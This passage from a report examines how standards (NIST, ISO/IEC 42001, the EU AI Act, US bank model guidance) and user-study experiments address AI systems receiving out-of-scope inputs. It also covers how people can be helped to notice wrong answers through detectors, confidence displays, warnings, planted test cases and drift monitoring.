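- Measure 2.4 and 3.3: monitor the system in use, and give users a way to report problems.
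- Manage 2.4 and 4.1: assign responsibility for switching off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and have a monitoring plan that includes users' input.

Measure 2.6 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework is unusually direct about out-of-scope inputs. It calls for systems that can fail safely when operating beyond their knowledge limits, but users may not notice a safe failure. Suppose a program that moves urgent X-rays up the queue receives an image it can't assess. If it leaves the image where it was in the queue, a radiologist will still read it, so the failure seems safe. But unless the program displays a notice that it made no assessment, she may take the lack of an urgent flag as a sign that the image is normal.

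The provisions on people mostly concern processes. A hospital could write an oversight procedure, train its doctors and review the procedure every year without measuring how many of the AI system's wrong answers the doctors catch. NIST does call for oversight processes to be "assessed". A strict reading could include such a measurement, but a looser one could require only a review of the documents.

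A later NIST report on monitoring, AI 800-4, gives human factors more prominence. It lists them among six categories that organisations should consider monitoring, according to *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, a summary by the software vendor RadarFirst. A hospital, for example, could track how often doctors override a program and whether they do so more often for patients outside the program's intended range.

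ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets them. Control A.9.4 requires the organisation to ensure that people use an AI system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation. Other controls cover information for users (A.8.2) and operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6). NIST, in a table matching its own framework to the final draft of the standard, pairs the standard's guidance on operation and monitoring with the framework's provision on retiring AI systems safely.

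A hospital can enforce the control on intended use only if someone recognises when a use is unintended. A rule against using an adult program on infants will stop a doctor who knows the rule and is deciding whether to use the program. But if scans reach the program automatically, an infant's scan can still get through unless the hospital also builds the rule into its software. An auditor who certifies the hospital's management would not necessarily test whether the software enforces the rule.

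### Intended purpose and instructions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement or credit assessment. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission. The later date would normally apply to a chest X-ray program.

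The European Commission's text of Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. The instructions, technical documentation and promotional materials all help determine that purpose, so advertising can widen it. If the instructions for a chest X-ray program exclude infants but a brochure promises that it works for every patient, a doctor who relied on the brochure when scanning an infant could argue that her use was intended. Drivers who heard that Tesla's system worked in all conditions were in a similar position, although the Act largely leaves cars to separate legislation.

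The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as the use of a system outside its intended purpose in a way that ordinary human behaviour could bring about. Forbidding an out-of-scope input therefore doesn't always free a provider from responsibility for it. If a hospital sends all its scans over one connection, a provider can easily foresee that a child's scan will sometimes reach a program intended for adults' scans.

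Article 13 requires the instructions to state the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", they must include specifications for the input data or relevant information about the training data. A recital, which explains the Act's aims, adds that deployers should learn about "intended and precluded uses".

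These requirements would fill some of the gaps in existing product summaries, but one of them makes the provider report performance for particular groups, when appropriate, only if they are groups "on which the system is intended to be used". If a provider excludes infants, that clause doesn't require it to measure how badly the program does on them. The hospital would know that infants are out of scope, but not whether the program is slightly worse for them or useless. The provider also gives the information to the hospital, as the deployer, so the doctor benefits only if the hospital passes it on in a form she will remember.

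### Human oversight and deployers' duties

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. These duties cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose.

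Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual for a law in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias. It requires providers to support awareness of this bias, but a person can know about it and still accept a wrong answer. Even physicians trained in AI did worse when ChatGPT's advice was flawed. The duty to help people detect anomalies is more relevant, though a silent failure doesn't look like an anomaly. Providers must build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 explicitly requires the system to flag an input outside its intended purpose.

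For deployers, Article 26 covers the remaining steps more fully:

- They must use the system according to its instructions.
- To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.
- They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them.
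- They must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a serious enough risk.

The rule on input data should oblige a hospital to keep infants' scans out of a program for adults, because the hospital decides which scans to send. The duty to suspend the system protects less against silent failures, because it begins only when the deployer has a reason for concern. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model came years after the model's release, and a hospital with only six months of logs could not reconstruct such a period. The provider must also monitor the system after sale. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, the Commission must now publish guidance on this monitoring by 2 September 2027, instead of a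 binding template for monitoring plans.

The Act has stricter rules for face recognition. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately verify it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate. Police also may not base a decision that harms a person legally solely on the output of a search like the one that identified Robert Williams. Neither rule would clearly have prevented his arrest. The detectives could have argued that they did not rely solely on the program because they also had the line-up, and two people could have separately confirmed the match from the same poor image. Detroit's new requirement for other evidence deals with this problem better.

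### When a new use makes the user's organisation a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation takes on the provider's legal duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who uses Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, to screen job applications, assuming Microsoft's terms forbid it. One lawyer quoted there calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because a company might become a provider without realising it.

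Failing to notice an out-of-scope use can therefore have legal as well as practical consequences. The 2026 amendments partly help by requiring the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" relevant to complying with the Act. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If Microsoft's ban counted as such a statement, the company that was screening applicants would have no right under Article 25 to learn how Copilot tends to fail at screening. The exception makes some sense because a provider can hardly document every use it has prohibited, but it may leave the organisation furthest outside the intended context with the least information.

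A single infant's X-ray would be unlikely to trigger this rule, because the hospital has not decided to change the program's purpose and the program was probably high-risk already. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, points out that the intended purpose of language models and agents can be harder to identify.

### American rules for bank models

Banks have used statistical models for decades, for example to predict which borrowers will default, and their regulators have long warned about misusing them. On 17 April 2026, three American agencies replaced their main guidance, from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the part of its examiners' handbook on models.

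The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, notes that even a sound model can be risky if someone misapplies it. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, sound practice is to consider analysing the new use and its limitations further, and to review existing controls. For example, if a bank wants to apply a car-loan model to small businesses, its analysts should examine whether the model suits businesses before anyone relies on it.

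Out-of-scope inputs can also arrive without anyone deciding to extend a model's use. A person who has just moved from abroad might apply for a car loan with no American credit history. The bank is using its model for the approved purpose, but the applicant may be unlike anyone in the training data. The guidance includes little that would help a loan officer recognise this, though it does note that users benefit from understanding a model's limitations and supplementing its output with other analysis.

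Monitoring might reveal the problem later. The agencies describe how a bank can check whether its model still performs well as its clients, products or market conditions change, and compare predictions with real outcomes. But a bank can observe repayment only on the loans it makes. Suppose 200 people with no credit history apply, and the bank follows its model in approving 120 and refusing 80. If 12 of the approved borrowers default, the bank will eventually see that in its records. If 60 of the refused applicants would have repaid, the records will never show it.

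The guidance also describes "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and influence question a model and get it changed if necessary. This is more demanding than asking each user to be careful. The guidance also expects banks to validate models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier withholds the code. Such an expert could investigate a loan officer's suspicion about a model, whereas some hospitals in the American survey did not know whether anyone was monitoring their models.

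But the agencies say that the guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no fixed interval for validating models at any bank, and the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that smaller community banks did not have to validate theirs every year. This flexibility can be sensible, since a yearly check may be excessive for a minor model and far too slow for one whose inputs change suddenly, as those of Michigan's sepsis model did in the pandemic.

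The guidance also explicitly excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore does not cover a bank's chatbot that gives a customer the wrong fee, though the agencies expect the bank's ordinary risk management to do so. The 2011 version covered generative AI only implicitly, according to the consulting firm Protiviti (2026). The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents, before considering further measures.

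### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

A rule that makes people responsible for catching an AI system's errors works only as well as they can catch them. Ben Green examined 40 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that they assumed people could do this. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight the policies require.

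Green (2021) argues that such policies can also let the companies that sell algorithms and the agencies that use them avoid responsibility. Suppose a benefits office adopts an unreliable program on the grounds that a caseworker will review every decision. If the program wrongly stops someone's payments, the office can blame the caseworker, even if she had two minutes for each case and no way to check the program's reasoning. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that he made a similar point about Google's email service, where reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule.

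Green proposes that institutions take over the main responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show that evidence supports any human oversight it plans. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

One reply is that Green's claim about people's abilities is too general. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment handled wrong suggestions far better than the least experienced, so experienced reviewers can catch a substantial share of errors. This reply is weaker for out-of-scope inputs, which may be unfamiliar even to experts or look normal.

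Supporters of the EU's approach could also point out that Article 14 acknowledges automation bias and requires providers to design systems so that effective oversight is possible. But *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is difficult to enforce. For example, the provider has no say in how many images a hospital requires a doctor to read in an hour. An inspector can confirm that the manual warns about automation bias, but can't easily establish whether the doctor was aware of it while reading her 90th image of the day.

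A more conceptual reply is that "oversight" refers to several different jobs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that policymakers and researchers often confuse it with control, a term the paper uses for operational measures taken before or during a system's use. A driver who must brake within seconds has to exercise control, whereas a committee that examines a year of crashes does not, and has time, colleagues and statistics that the driver lacks. Evidence that people miss errors in the moment is therefore a strong objection to rules that rely on the driver, but a much weaker one to rules that rely on the committee. However, the committee can act only after some of the harm has happened.

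Green's proposal also has limits. It covers only government agencies, so it would not apply to a private hospital, a bank or a carmaker. An agency could meet the demand for evidence with an experiment in which staff caught errors on ordinary cases, which would reveal little about whether they recognise cases the system was not meant for. Even after the public has approved a system, someone still has to decide each case. But the demand for evidence does address a weakness in the other documents, none of which clearly requires an organisation to measure how often its users catch wrong answers before relying on them to do so.

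### Which document covers which step

The frameworks and laws cover monitoring most completely and signals from the system itself least consistently. They mostly provide for informing and training users, but leave open whether users will notice when a system acts on inputs outside its intended context.

| Document | Keeping unsuitable inputs out | Signals from the system | The user's recognition | Later detection | Legal force |
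|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnitzer and colleagues | ODD specification | Confidence levels, behaviour on rare inputs | Transparency, but no hazard for failing to notice | Periodic checks for drift | Voluntary |
| NIST | Documented scope and knowledge limits (Map 2.2, 3.3) | Safe failure beyond knowledge limits (Measure 2.6) | Proficiency and oversight processes (Map 3.4, 3.5) | Monitoring and user reports (Measure 2.4, 3.3; Manage 4.1) | Voluntary |
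| ISO/IEC 42001 | Use according to documentation (A.9.4) | No specific control | Information for users (A.8.2) | Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Voluntary, with optional certification |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Instructions and input data (Articles 13 and 26) | No explicit duty in Articles 13 or 14 to flag unsuitable inputs | Understanding of limits, awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | Monitoring by deployer and provider | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
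| American bank guidance | Analysis before a new use | Not specifically covered | Understanding of limits, complementary analysis | Monitoring and comparison with outcomes | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI and agents |

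## Tests of measures meant to help users notice

An organisation can easily make its users more suspicious of an AI system, but the experiments with defendants showed that scepticism helps only if it is selective. A simple test of any measure is therefore whether it widens the gap between the share of right answers that users accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. If a warning lowers the first share from 80% to 70% and the second from 60% to 50%, the gap stays at 20 percentage points and users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

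Few experiments have tested such measures on out-of-scope inputs, so much of the evidence concerns ordinary errors.

### How an out-of-distribution detector works

An out-of-distribution detector flags an input when its score crosses a threshold. The simplest kind uses the model's own confidence as the score. In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that classifiers tend to be less confident in their top answer for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so a program can flag any input where that confidence is below, say, 70%. This takes almost no extra computation, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong.

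Other detectors measure distance. Before a neural network gives its answer, it converts an image into a list of numbers, called features. A developer can calculate the average features μ of the training images in each class, and a matrix Σ that describes how widely the features spread around those averages. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed scoring a new image *x*, with features f(*x*), by its distance from the nearest class average:

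D(*x*) = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of √[(f(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(*x*) − μ_c)]

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, an image that scores 65 has a distance of 3.

The developer then runs the detector on in-scope images and sets the threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of them. The rate of false flags will stay at that level as long as the in-scope inputs stay the same. The share of out-of-scope inputs it will catch depends on inputs the developer hasn't seen.

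Detectors do best on inputs that a person would also find odd. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020), Cao, Huang and colleagues tested them on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides. The detectors worked well on some kinds of unsuitable image but missed those that were close to the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in everyday photographs. The best detectors separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC above 0.9 when the unfamiliar images were clearly different, such as close-ups of textures, but a little under 0.8 when they showed objects similar to those the model was trained to recognise. The detectors did worse still when the test also included familiar objects in unusual conditions, which the model was supposed to handle.

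Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better engineering won't fully solve this. A model trained to separate cats from dogs learns features that distinguish the two, and an aeroplane may happen to have the features of a cat. By the same reasoning, a network trained to find disease in adults need not learn features that distinguish adults from infants. An age check like SmartChest's distinguishes them more reliably, so detectors are most useful for boundaries that nobody thought to write down.

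### Why most flags are false

In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 cases are out of scope. If a detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it raises 18 true flags and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of its flags are correct. False flags outnumber true ones because there are 49 times as many in-scope cases as out-of-scope ones.

An answer can be right even when its input is correctly flagged as out of scope. In the example, the system gets 40% of out-of-scope cases and 5% of the rest wrong, so about ten of the 67 flagged answers are wrong. A flag thus raises the chance of an error from 5.7% to about 14%. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as a needless check, the user's threshold β should fall from 0.83 to about 0.30, which makes every flagged answer worth checking unless something suggests it is right. But she will find nothing wrong about six times out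 of seven, and she may stop checking.

These figures are optimistic for inputs that resemble the training data. If a detector's scores for in-scope and out-of-scope cases follow bell curves of equal width and its AUROC is 0.78, it will catch only about six of the 20 out-of-scope cases while flagging 5% of the in-scope ones. To catch 18, it would have to flag more than 550 in-scope cases.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how primary care clinicians responded to reminders from older hospital software. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit. These reminders weren't out-of-distribution flags, but a doctor who already receives many alerts would probably respond to such flags in much the same way.

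A detector can also make users less careful about the cases it misses. In the example, it fails to flag two of the 20 out-of-scope cases, and a user who knows that the program checks for unsuitable inputs may assume that these two are suitable. Drivers could have made the same assumption when Tesla's detector gave no warning in fog.

### Flagging an answer or withholding it

A program that detects an unsuitable input can show its answer with a flag or withhold the answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) compared these options in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. They varied whether people saw the AI's prediction and whether they learned that the system had deferred to them because it might be unreliable. People did best when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. Apparently, a doubtful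 answer can influence people even when they know it is doubtful.

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues also tested withholding AI predictions, this time from clinicians. They asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat hospital patients described in case studies. The clinicians' accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and said so, accuracy rose to 64%. The margins of error were about ten points either way, so the exact size of the recovery is uncertain.

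However, when the system withheld its answer, the clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who had no AI. Perhaps some of them took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A message such as "not assessed: read this image as if no program were available" might prevent this, but the experiment did not test one.

Withholding flagged answers also removes right ones. In the calculation above, withholding all 67 would remove about ten wrong answers and 57 right ones. Withholding makes sense if the user can do the task well alone, as a children's radiologist could with an infant's X-ray. If she can't, she needs someone to refer the case to. The program could instead ask for her own reading first and then show its flagged answer, which would keep the 57 right answers available.

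### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence figure gives users more detail than a flag because it can vary from answer to answer. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested two such figures on 272 people, who judged from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each person judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether their judgment was right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

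One group saw the model's confidence in each prediction. Another saw a self-assessment from a second model that the researchers had trained to predict where the first would be wrong. The second model sorted people into groups and gave the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals", for example 82.5%.

| What people saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
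| Prediction and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80% that the AI achieved alone, which is unusual in these experiments. Knowing the overall accuracy helped very little.

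The researchers had chosen the eight wrong predictions so that the AI was suitably unsure about half of them and overconfident about the rest. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either figure followed the unsure predictions less often and the overconfident ones more often. So the figures helped people reject wrong answers only when the figures were informative. The self-assessment has the same weakness on out-of-scope inputs, because the second model learned from the same data as the first and had no examples showing how accurate the AI is for a kind of person missing from those data.

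In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to name the objects in distorted photographs. Each person answered, saw the advice of one of three classifiers and then gave a final answer. Displaying the classifier's confidence increased the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier but reduced them by 23% with the worst. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, that would be a rise to about 73% or a fall to about 64%.

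The worst classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, with no extra training on distorted ones, so most of the test images were out of distribution for it. Its confidence also matched its accuracy least well. Yet showing people that confidence raised their odds of switching from their first answer by 56%. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of poor accuracy from that of misleading confidence. A user may well face both on an out-of-scope input, so a hospital shouldn't display a classifier's confidence for a type of scanner on which nobody has checked it.

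### Teaching users how AI fails

Training could help people use such signals better, or manage without them. After their 2021 experiment on unfamiliar cases, Chiang and Yin tested training in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022). They randomly assigned people to different machine learning tutorials or to none, and tested everyone on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases. The tutorials varied in how interactive they were and how much they covered. Some tutorials helped some people, notably those already fairly good at the task, rely on the model more appropriately. It is plausible that skilled people would benefit more, because someone who learns to doubt the model still has to find a better answer herself.

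Letting people find a system's faults for themselves went badly in a test by He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), reported in *To Err Is AI!*. They asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with the help of an AI that highlighted the words behind its advice. After ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise in which they examined eight more reviews, corrected the highlights, judged whether the advice was right and then saw how well they had done. Everyone then judged another ten reviews.

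Among people who did the exercise, average accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They got no better at estimating how often the AI was right. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also got no better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong (61%, down from 64%). The exercise seems to have made people reject good advice more often without helping them spot bad advice.

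Part of the problem may be that the AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the exercise, but on only a fifth of the others. He and colleagues chose the higher rate to make people think critically, but people may have taken it as typical. Tiredness might also explain some of the drop, since the study took 51 minutes on average. A better exercise might use a realistic error rate and teach people to recognise the kind of case the AI gets wrong. The interactive explanations described earlier didn't improve accuracy either.

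### Warnings about error

The simplest measure is a sentence warning users that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute tested this with a simulated medical task in which people classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly and got the other ten wrong, all of which had the same mixture of colours. Its errors were therefore concentrated in one kind of input, as they often are with out-of-scope cases.

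The task was easy enough for people to catch the errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), students without AI misclassified an average of 0.7 of the ten critical samples, compared with 2.2 for students with AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) added warnings before the task. The table gives the share of critical samples that people misclassified while the AI was advising them.

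| Experiment | Participants | Message | Errors without message | Errors with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 29% | 13% |
| 1 | 175 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 29% | 20% |
| 2 | 198 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | About 30% | 17% |
| 3 | 243, including 78 without AI | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 35% | 32% |

In the first two experiments, the warnings passed the test set out above. People followed fewer wrong recommendations but made about as many errors as before on samples where the AI was right, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. The two ways of stating the AI's accuracy did not differ significantly from each other. However, only "20% wrong" was significantly better than no message, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

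The third experiment repeated the second, but the warning made no significant difference while the AI was advising participants. Those without AI misclassified only 4% of the critical samples, so even the warned group made eight times as many errors. After the AI was switched off, unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than those who had never had AI, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection against learning the AI's mistakes. But the error rates of the warned and unwarned groups (15% and 24%) did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this is weak.

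People also followed wrong recommendations when they knew roughly how often the AI failed. In the first experiment, those who received no message estimated afterwards that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%, but they didn't apply that knowledge to the samples it got wrong. A general warning has the same limitation because it applies equally to every answer. It may prompt a user to look again, which is enough when the error is visible, as it was here, but a doctor who looked again at the infant's chest might still see disease.

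### Richer advice

Designers often hope that users will spot errors if they can see how a system reached its answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, gave overall advice based on photographs and technical details. Some people also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the details, and some saw written explanations. The AI judged 75% of the cars correctly.

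| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap (points) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

The last column shows the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, which rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. People accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice, and this raised their score because most of the advice was right. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of it. The gap between how often they accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice hardly changed, and they overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%).

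This kind of improvement can become a loss when the AI is less accurate. If people's rates of accepting right and wrong advice stayed the same, the richest display would help only where the AI was right more than about 47% of the time. On out-of-scope inputs where the AI was right 40% of the time, the display would lower the share of correct decisions from 53.4% to 52.2%.

When the separate assessments of the photographs and the details agreed, showing them to people reduced the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them a disagreement changed almost nothing. Yet the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, and both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they disagree, and telling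 users what the disagreement implies about reliability. This would work only in systems where disagreement predicts errors.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing measures interrupt people so that they think about a case instead of accepting the first answer. For example, an organisation can require users to record their own judgement before the AI's answer appears. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such measures on 199 people. On average across the three, participants relied less on wrong advice than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants liked the most effective measures least, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

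In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI. When the radiologists had to give a provisional reading before seeing the AI's, they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't make them slower. It made them more sceptical of the AI but didn't clearly make them better at telling when it was wrong. The scepticism may have arisen because people become attached to an answer once they have given it.

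For out-of-scope inputs, a first judgement still has the clear advantage of recording what the user thought before the AI could influence her. The organisation can then count users' disagreements with the AI and look for patterns. If doctors disagree with the program about 8% of adults but 40% of infants, something is wrong with the program, the doctors or both. But a driver has no time to record a first judgement, and people usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't have an answer.

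### Planted test cases

Airport screeners rarely find weapons, so to keep them looking, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether she caught the fake one. An organisation could do the same for people who use AI by occasionally showing them a wrong answer to an old case whose result is known.

The idea rests on research into visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in simulated luggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The same group later traced most of this effect to people's threshold for reporting a target, rather than their ability to see it, and found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback could lower the threshold again. Planted cases would therefore probably make AI users check more, including when they don't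 need to, but might not make wrong answers easier to recognise.

Researchers have often planted wrong AI answers to measure how people respond, as in the mammography and coding experiments. The case for planting them routinely to keep people alert comes mostly from security. Routine planting would at least give an organisation an estimate of how many wrong answers its users catch, which most organisations lack. The organisation would need to pool results, because a doctor who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The planted cases should also include out-of-scope inputs, such as an infant's X-ray, or they will measure only how well people catch ordinary errors.

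A planted answer could affect a patient if the software fails to remove it in time. A user who suspects a test may also dismiss a real warning sign as part of it. If she feels her employer is trying to catch her out, she may start rejecting correct answers to be safe.

### Audits and monitoring for drift

Audits rely on an auditor, rather than users, to notice errors. The auditor compares the AI's answers with the correct ones in a sample of completed cases, a method borrowed from manufacturing and accounting. But as calculated earlier, a random audit of 1% of cases finds an out-of-scope error only about once in every 12,500 cases.

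If the auditors still examine ten of every 1,000 cases but pick them from the 67 that a detector flagged, they will find about one such error in every 1,000 cases, 13 times as many as without the detector. They should still check some unflagged cases, since the detector misses two of the 20 out-of-scope ones. False flags matter less to auditors, who expect most of the cases they examine to be fine, than to a busy doctor, who may start ignoring the flags.

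Drift monitoring looks for changes in the whole stream of inputs. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of Covid-19. They found that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in its inputs. The success of methods that examined the inputs depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics.

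Tracking the number of flags can also reveal a change in the cases the system receives. If the share of out-of-scope cases doubles from 20 to 40 in every 1,000, the expected number of flags rises from 67 to 84. Chance alone typically moves the count by about eight, so one high week could be a coincidence, but several in a row are unlikely to be. Someone then has to find out what changed. The extra flags might come from a new scanner that the system handles well, or from a children's ward that has started sending its images to a program for adults.
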